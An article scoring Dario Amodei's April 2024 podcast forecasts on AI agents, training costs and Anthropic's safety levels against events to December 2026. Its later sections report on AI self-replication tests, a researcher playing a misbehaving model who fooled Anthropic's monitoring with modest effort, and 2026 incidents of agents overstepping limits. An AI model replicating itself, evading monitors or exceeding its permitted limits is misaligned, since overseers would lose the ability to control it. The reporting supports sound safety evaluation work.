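# Dario Amodei's April 2024 forecasts on The Ezra Klein Show, checked against events to December 2026

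## What Amodei forecast in April 2024 and how it can be scored

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 12 April 2024 the New York Times released a 92-minute podcast interview with him, The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024). Amodei gave dated forecasts of when AI systems would start to operate computers for people, what the next models would cost to train, and when models would reach two levels on Anthropic's own scale of danger. He also talked about AI's power to persuade, but gave no dates. Most of the dates have passed, so most of the forecasts can be checked.

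Amodei had spent five years at OpenAI, where he led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, before co-founding Anthropic. He stood to gain if people believed his forecasts. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, which many people thought was the strongest model available, and Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in the company.

### Scaling laws and the argument from induction

Amodei based all his dates on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. He told Klein that he had looked at GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018, when training a model cost about $10,000. He and his colleagues varied model size and the amount of data, found that the results followed smooth curves, and extended them to budgets of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

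The curves directly track a model's error at predicting text. Predicting from them that a model could help someone make a pathogen requires a further guess about which abilities appear at which error rate, and there is no formula for it. Amodei similarly called the underlying technology eerily predictable, but thought it very hard to foresee when the public would take notice.

Amodei expected the curves to continue because the predictions had come true for a few years. "I'm just expecting by induction that they continue to be correct," he said, adding that he didn't know whether they would. Klein had already objected in his introduction that these are observations, not laws, and that they cover a few years of data rather than a few hundred.

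So far the induction looks good. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored a record 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The index measures capability, so the score doesn't settle how much of the gain came from scale alone, which is what Amodei was betting on.

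### The danger scale as it stood in April 2024

Understanding two of the forecasts requires some knowledge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is voluntary and ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards.

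A chess program is ASL-1. At ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude and its rivals, a model shows early signs of dangerous ability, such as giving information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and run on its own. Anthropic's threshold for autonomy was passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task.

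On the show, Amodei described ASL-3 in terms of biology and cyberattacks and left out autonomy. When Klein pressed him to be specific, he described a substantial increase in the risk of biological misuse relative to a Google search, as national security experts would judge it. He suggested this might mean that AI accounts for 20 percent of the total risk of biological attack, or that it increases the risk by 20 percent. These differ slightly, because a 20 percent share of the total means AI has raised the earlier risk by 25 percent, while a 20 percent increase makes AI's share about 17 percent. Neither measure was in the policy, and he said the company was still refining its test.

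ASL-4 was even vaguer. When Anthropic launched the policy, it said the level was too far from the systems of the time to define. Amodei told Klein that the company hadn't fully specified it, but he described what it would mean for misuse and autonomy. On misuse, an ASL-4 model would greatly strengthen states such as North Korea, China or Russia, which is much harder than helping "random people". On autonomy, ASL-4 models would be "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild."

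That second description sets a lower bar than the policy did. Under Anthropic's "early guess" at ASL-4, a model would be "unambiguously capable" of replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown indefinitely, though focused human effort could still stop it. On misuse, AI would have become the main source of national security risk in some major area. A model could also qualify if its theft would give a malicious AI programme a massive boost, which Amodei didn't mention. He added "probably persuasion", which the guess did not include. A model could therefore fit what he told Klein without meeting the policy's criteria, or the reverse.

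Amodei talked about "reaching" ASL-3 as if it were a kind of model, but Anthropic's footnote defined the term mainly as a set of safety measures and allowed its use for models as shorthand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the October version, used the term for the safeguards. The company has revised the policy several times since, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

### The claims and their wording

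The table gives the forecasts in the order in which their windows close, counting months from the date of the interview.

| Subject | Amodei's words | Window closes | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of models then in training | "closer in cost to $1 billion" | Early 2025 | Flat statement: "that's already happening" |
| Models that act on websites and computers | "three to 18 months, with increasing levels of ability" | October 2025 | "All of that is coming", softened by "I don't know" |
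| ASL-3 | "could easily happen this year or next year" | End of 2025 | Possibility, leaning towards likely |
| Models that act on websites and computers, working well | "3 to 24 months or something like that" | April 2026 | A guess: "I'm not sure" |
| Cost of models in 2025 and 2026 | "more towards $5 or $10 billion" | End of 2026 | "I think" |
| ASL-4 | "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028" | End of 2028 | Bare possibility: "I could be wrong" |
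| AI persuasion in politics, advertising, even new religions | "Someday in the future"; "a few years from now" | None | A worry |

As a baseline for his cost figures, Amodei estimated that the models of the time cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, or about $33 million to $300 million.

Some of the most quotable numbers in the interview came from Klein. In the introduction, he paraphrased Amodei as expecting science-fiction systems in "two to five years", but Amodei never gives that range in the conversation itself. Klein also extrapolated the rising cost of training and asked whether $100 billion came next. Amodei said he basically agreed, but he went on to endorse the more general point that training was getting too expensive for anyone without a large backer. He later used $100 billion himself as a hypothetical budget for a government that wanted to build a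 model.

Amodei mentioned other dates as hypotheticals, not forecasts. He said "Let's say we get to 2025, and we demonstrate something truly scary" to explain how a coalition for restraint might form, and he gave a one-year pause in 2027 as an example of a pause that might be feasible. He did expect a supply crunch in chips, data centres and energy within "the next few years", but did not say how large it would be.

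### Three questions for scoring

1. Did it happen by the date, under the definition that applied in April 2024?
2. How easily could events have proved him wrong?
3. Does Anthropic itself decide the outcome?

Unless the definition is fixed in advance, a scorer can choose the verdict by choosing the measure. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, assessed a later Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked it false "in the relevant sense" and ruled out the number of lines as a measure. Someone who counted lines might have marked it differently. A fair score for the 2024 forecasts uses what Amodei and his company meant by the words at the time, even where they have since changed the meaning.

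The ASL forecasts are the hardest to prove wrong. If "could easily happen" means a 60 percent chance, Amodei could have pointed to the other 40 percent had ASL-3 not arrived by the end of 2025. "Could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028" is weaker still, since someone who gave it one chance in five could honestly say it. Failure would barely count against forecasts like these, so they deserve credit for success only to the extent that informed people would have bet the other way. Klein was plainly startled ("Oh, Jesus Christ"), but seven months earlier Anthropic had written that its ASL-3 constraints might become relevant "in the next year or two". Amodei's ASL-3 forecast more or less restated the company's published planning assumption.

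Anthropic designs the tests for its own levels, runs them, and judges the results. Under version 1.0, if a model triggered a test for which the company had no safeguards ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate further. It could then conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training. Anthropic also wanted the tests to trigger early, when a model had been trained with roughly a sixth of the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) at which it would become dangerous. So an announcement that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards is good evidence of Anthropic's judgement and somewhat weaker evidence of the danger. Declaring a higher level also commits the company to expensive obligations, which complicates its incentives.

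### The agents forecast

The forecast about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks, not just answer questions) is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Amodei wanted models that could go to websites and take actions on a user's computer, such as ordering a car, reserving a restaurant and dealing with the other people on a trip. Klein added two test cases, a junior software engineer's work and a five-year-old's birthday party.

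Amodei thought little stood in the way of agents that could do such tasks. The main obstacle was that errors accumulate over the 20 or 30 steps a task can take. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes 30 steps without error about 21 percent of the time. That rises to 74 percent at 99 percent per step, and to 97 percent at the 99.9 percent he mentioned. Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference to whether an agent is usable. He expected larger models to supply most of those gains, with some further work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on safety.

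He then guessed at one to four more generations of models, each taking four to eight months, and turned that into "3 to 24 months". Multiplying his figures gives four to 32 months, and 32 months from the interview is December 2026. The forecast should be scored against his stated deadline of April 2026, though the longer one is also relevant.

Agents arrived well within the 18 months. In October 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. Both were early and limited, but that doesn't count against the forecast, because Amodei had said "with increasing levels of ability".

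One outside measure of how well agents worked by April 2026 is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. It gives agents 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields from architecture to video animation, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17 percent, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 16.1 percent in results published around July 2026. At the April deadline, the best published agent was therefore still failing at least 95 percent of the projects.

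The index is a harsh test of what Amodei said. Its median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, far longer than ordering a cake. He had also told Klein that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that deal with the wider world, and much of the index is design work. But models also fell short in tests of more ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and the top models averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If the models of November 2026 fell short of that standard, those of April very probably did too.

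Progress was very fast soon after the deadline. Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent on the Remote Labor Index, nearly four times the previous record and more than six times the best result when the index launched in October 2025. Part of that gain came from the set-up. In the July round, a second agent inspected the work as a fussy client would and sent it back for repair, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other new models had $50. But that distinction matters little to a customer who wants the job done. The "working well" forecast looks too early by at least some months, but right about the direction of progress.

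Events could easily have proved the arrival forecast wrong, since it would have failed if nobody had shipped such a product by October 2025. But Amodei also said that basically all the big AI companies were working on it, so he could partly see what was coming. The "working well" part was much harder to prove wrong, because he never said how well.

Anthropic also influenced the result, since it released the kind of product its chief executive had predicted six months earlier. This was partly a company following its own plans. OpenAI's Operator is therefore better evidence, because it would have fulfilled the forecast in the ninth month even if Anthropic had released nothing.

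## The cost of training a model, 2024 to 2026

Amodei's cost forecast includes numbers, but they are hard to check because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on a training run. Most of the evidence consists of outside estimates.

Amodei told Klein that training cost about $100 million for the models of early 2024 and closer to $1 billion for those due in late 2024 or early 2025, and that he expected it to reach "$5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

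Amodei had given earlier dates seven months before, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He then expected several companies to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. By April 2024 he expected the $1 billion models a few months later than he had before, and the $10 billion models up to a year later.

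The schedule then more or less held. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of models costing "100 million, a billion, $10 billion to train, which now we're getting to". It isn't clear whether "which" meant the $10 billion or the whole range. In early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine a model that cost $1 billion last year and a successor costing $10 billion. He warned that these numbers were stylised, so they aren't a disclosure of actual costs.

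### What counts as the cost

Amodei told Klein that by cost he meant the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the rental price. That leaves out failed experiments, data centre construction and salaries. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the models it studied.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, rented for about $2 an hour. At that price, running 100,000 of them for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours and costs about $480 million. A $5 billion run of the same length needs about a million chips, and a $10 billion run needs about two million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire stock of computing power around the end of 2025 equalled about 1.7 million H100s. A $5 billion run would have used about 60 percent of that stock for 100 days, and OpenAI also needed computing power to serve its customers. A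 $10 billion run of that length would have needed more computing power than OpenAI had.

People often use "cost" for two bigger things. One is research compute, which is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments and failed runs. The other is the price of building the computing capacity. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that 50,000 chips of the H100's generation cost around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At $2 an hour, that would rent a chip for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. So buying the chips for a 100-day run costs roughly four times as much as renting them, even without counting buildings and power lines.

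### The evidence for 2024 and early 2025

Few training costs have been disclosed, but Amodei gave one in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier, which would be between January and April 2024. So around the time he told Klein that models in training cost closer to $1 billion, Anthropic was training a model, or had just finished training one, for less than a tenth of that. He described Sonnet as mid-sized, and his forecast was presumably about the largest models, but the figure still puts at least one leading model near the bottom of his range for early 2024.

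He wrote the essay a week after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed investors with a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a strong and very cheap model it had released about a month before the essay. The company put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that DeepSeek had calculated this as if it rented its chips, which it didn't, and had left out its other runs. Amodei accepted the figure for the single run, but cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, or nearly 180 times the stated cost of the run.

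The forecast was about the most expensive models, so DeepSeek's low cost doesn't refute it. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with that trend.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a fairer test of the $1 billion step. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. The midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $480 million, and the maximums give $1.2 billion, so a billion-dollar run is possible but unlikely. Epoch relied on indirect evidence, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and did not have OpenAI's accounts.

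In absolute terms, $480 million is closer to $100 million than to $1 billion. By ratio, which is how people who work with scaling laws tend to think, it is "closer in cost to $1 billion", since it is about half that amount but nearly five times $100 million. Amodei had also said his $100 million figure could be off by a factor of two or three. I think this step of the forecast was neither a clear miss nor a hit.

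### The evidence for later 2025 and 2026

The last step in Amodei's forecast was a training run about ten times bigger, and no known run comes near it. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch got the same cost using rental rates as it did using electricity and the depreciation of purchased chips. But both calculations relied on chip-hours that Epoch had inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the chip-hours, the largest source of error, are right.

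A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so GPT-5, released in August 2025, had not displaced it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Amodei's forecast required costs to reach 50 to 100 times his $100 million baseline. In 2024 Epoch AI extended the existing trend and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a forecast that has been more accurate so far.

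These estimates cover only known training runs, and companies don't have to report theirs. The estimates also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a $5 billion run in late 2026 is still possible.

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's total spending on research compute reached the bottom of Amodei's "$5 or $10 billion" in 2024, a year before he expected a single training run to cost that much. Epoch used press reports of OpenAI's investor documents to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, plus $1.8 billion on serving users. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread some costs over several years. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on final training runs, according to Briefly's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost*, a summary of Epoch's analysis. Most of the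 rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

Anthropic disclosed its total compute and infrastructure expense in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing and amended a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

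Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute for all purposes in the first nine months of 2026. The share that went to research can only be estimated. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them, which makes training about 60 percent of the total. Amodei used 50 percent in his illustration for Patel. At either share, Anthropic spent roughly $10 billion on research compute in those nine months. It could have afforded a $5 billion training run, but the totals don't show whether it made one.

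Construction costs are far higher still. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Because these commitments span two decades, they are not directly comparable with the cost of one model.

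| Forecast | One training run (Amodei's meaning) | A company's research compute for a year | Building the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $100 million, early 2024 | Right, towards the low end of his range | Too low: Anthropic's computing for all purposes cost $433 million in 2023 | Too low: about $400 million for the chips alone |
| Closer to $1 billion, late 2024 or early 2025 | Borderline: about $480 million for GPT-4.5 | Too low: about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | Too low: about $2 billion for 100,000 chips |
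| $5 billion to $10 billion, 2025 and 2026 | Missed in 2025; no known run close by July 2026 | Right: roughly $10 billion at Anthropic in nine months of 2026 | Far too low: $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre |

No single definition of cost makes all three steps correct. If cost means spending on research compute, the last step is correct but the first two are wrong.

### Why spending grew faster than the cost of a run

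Part of the answer is that companies changed how they train models. Until 2023 they mostly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that this stage was still so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Epoch AI assumed that the second stage for OpenAI's early reasoning models took only 1 to 30 percent as much computing as training the models they were built on. A company could get a much better model without paying for a much bigger pretraining run. But Amodei expected companies to raise their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions, so the saving may have been temporary.

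Chips also got cheaper per unit of computing. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the price of a unit fell 30 percent a year, for example, training costs would grow only 3.5-fold a year.

Better algorithms are a less straightforward explanation. They let a company reach a given level of ability for less money, but Amodei argued in the DeepSeek essay that companies put all such savings back into training smarter models, and so spend more overall. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that he was right about the spending but wrong about where it would go. The money went back into AI development, but mostly into experiments rather than one enormous final run.

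Amodei later gave Patel a reason a company might not do the largest training run it could afford. He said returns to training are logarithmic, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A company already spending $50 billion a year on training might do better to spend another $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. He added that companies buy computing power before they know how much demand there will be, and that when demand is higher than expected, less is left for research. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so many customers were competing with its researchers for chips.

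### The supply crunch

Amodei told Klein that Anthropic had secured the computing power it needed for 2024 and probably for 2025. He thought demand would start to "strain the capabilities of the semiconductor industry" from 2026 to 2028, and he expected shortages of chips, data centres and power.

The chip shortage came when Amodei said it would. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic could not keep up with demand, and its customers ran into usage limits and outages. By June, Bogaart and colleagues had reported an estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold.

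He was less accurate about the mechanism. He pointed out that the industry still mostly made processors for ordinary computers, and expected trouble when it tried to switch to AI chips. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks of 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, not the processors themselves. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips has risen from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent.

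In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had short-term agreements for computing power totalling $5 billion, according to MarketWatch. Anthropic wrote in its filing that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without it Anthropic would have stayed in profit.

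Chip scarcity only partly explains this. Short-term rentals normally cost more than long-term ones, and Anthropic had chosen to buy cautiously. Amodei told Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought for a boom and was wrong by a single year. A bolder buyer would have needed fewer emergency rentals, but would have been bidding for the same limited supply.

There is less evidence on power. According to Epoch AI, xAI appears to have run the Grok 4 data centre mainly on mobile gas turbines, which suggests that a grid connection was too slow or too small. At the CFR event in March 2025, Amodei estimated that the industry might need 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027, about as much as the United States had added to its grid in 2024. Of his April 2024 forecasts, the one on chips has already come true, but the one on power runs to 2028 and is still unresolved.

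## The arrival of ASL-3 and ASL-4

Amodei's forecast window for ASL-3 ran to the end of 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so he was right in the plainest sense. But Anthropic had changed the definition of ASL-3 after his forecast, and it never established that the model it was protecting was dangerous.

### How the definition of ASL-3 changed

In version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic reserved "ASL" for safeguards and introduced capability thresholds, the model abilities that require those safeguards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. This was close to what Amodei had told Klein about biology, so that part of his forecast still applied after the change.

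From October 2024, early signs of autonomy (the ability to copy itself and run on its own) were no longer enough to place a model at ASL-3. They counted only as a "checkpoint", which required Anthropic to test the model further but not to strengthen its protections.

Models very probably met the old autonomy test, which used tasks of two to eight hours, before the deadline. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. METR's tasks were different from those on Anthropic's list, but the old test was more lenient because it allowed ten tries at each task. By March 2026 METR's estimate of the same measure was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and much stronger model, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can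 barely measure Claude Mythos*.

Amodei had also mentioned cyberattacks, but Anthropic never made them a formal trigger. The old policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that listing in February 2026 without explaining why. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyber is also missing from the core threat models in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. A model could therefore have become dangerous in one of the two ways Amodei described without meeting a formal trigger.

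### Claude Opus 4 and the evidence of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which included classifiers (AI filters that check the model's inputs and outputs) to block help with weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. The company called this precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4.

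Anthropic based this judgement partly on a trial described in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Both averages are give or take 13 points. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day without ASL-3 protections, averaged 42 percent.

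Anthropic thought that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was just under 2.8 times, but the margins of error were very wide. The uplift would be only 1.3 times if the true averages were 38 and 50 percent, but more than six times if they were 12 and 76 percent. The result is too imprecise to show whether the model's risk was acceptable. The trial also measured the quality of written plans, whereas Amodei had told Klein about the risk of an actual attack, and many people who can write a good plan could never carry it out.

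Better evidence has been hard to get. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the studies end.

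In July 2025 OpenAI gave its "High" rating for biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer. A model gets that rating if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. So within two months, two rival companies with different definitions could no longer rule out that their models had reached the thresholds they had set. This makes it less likely that Anthropic announced ASL-3 merely to make its chief executive look right, but neither company had demonstrated the danger.

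If the forecast was that Anthropic would activate ASL-3 safeguards by the end of 2025, it was correct. However, eight days before activating the security standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. In August 2026, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

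If the forecast was that a model would substantially increase the risk of biological misuse by the end of 2025, nobody has shown that it came true. Anthropic has come closest to saying so in its August 2026 Risk Report, eight months after the deadline, where it wrote only that its models "may" provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors.

### Why Anthropic will not declare ASL-4

Anthropic will never officially confirm or refute Amodei's forecast for ASL-4, because it has abandoned the scale.

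In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped that promise and committed instead to reviewing its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still had some thresholds above ASL-3 for a while, and it ruled that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the one for autonomy, as METR noted in a review of a later report. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped using ASLs for future capabilities but kept its ASL-3 protections.

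Anthropic mainly argued that one developer can't meet the higher standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, it would fall behind and less careful companies would lead. It also thought the old rule gave it a reason not to declare new levels.

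Critics object that Anthropic loosened the rule just as its models were approaching it, and the timing supports them. The old policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out. Two weeks later, a new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that would double the pace of progress. Anthropic also had weak evidence that its models were still below the threshold. The models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found the conclusion inadequately supported.

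In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic then concluded that its models might give significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. Anthropic said the revision more closely matched the threat it was worried about.

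Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mostly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but they later viewed it more positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and an escape clause already let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would break. That is a reasonable defence of dropping the pause, but it works less well for the thresholds, because a company that can't put a safeguard in place can still report that its model needs one.

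### ASL-4 by Amodei's description: states

Without an official answer, the forecast can only be judged by what Amodei told Klein. Apart from persuasion, he gave two criteria, the first being that a model would greatly strengthen a state such as North Korea.

The strongest evidence that this has happened comes from hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

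Cryptography may matter more. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, disclosed that the companies had found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, restricted access to the findings, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The biggest intelligence agencies devote much of their work to finding flaws in the codes that protect communications. A state without such an agency would gain a lot from a model that could find them, though how much depends on details the companies have kept secret.

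Attackers' actual use of AI has been less impressive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

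These findings are compatible, because the attackers mostly weren't using the best models. Amodei's criterion was about what a model could do for a state that had it, and the strongest models of 2026 plausibly meet that criterion for cyber operations. If the criterion instead requires that some state has already become much more powerful, the evidence doesn't show that it has been met.

### ASL-4 by Amodei's description: survival in the wild

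The second criterion was that models would be "pretty close" to replicating and surviving in the wild. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute built a test for this called RepliBench, which breaks replication into parts: getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a company, installing them elsewhere, and staying running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 categories, given ten attempts at each task. It could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but it had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent.

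Doing each part in a laboratory is easier than doing them all in sequence while people try to stop you. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a minimal unauthorised deployment, but not a large, well-hidden or robust one. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and a model does most of its planning in text that a company can read. Incidents in test environments in July 2026 added to the concern that agents may overstep the limits their developers set.

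So the models of early 2026 could more or less replicate themselves, but probably could not survive for long. Whether this counts as "pretty close" is subjective. They clearly fell short of the standard in Anthropic's 2023 guess, a model that could avoid shutdown indefinitely.

### Automated research, the nearest thing to an official answer

Anthropic's 2023 guess also counted a model as ASL-4 if stealing it would massively boost a malicious AI programme. The closest test of this is the threshold for automated research that the company kept. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that could compress two years of progress into one would have needed at least ASL-4 security.

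In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely lower but could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Still, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold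 by then.

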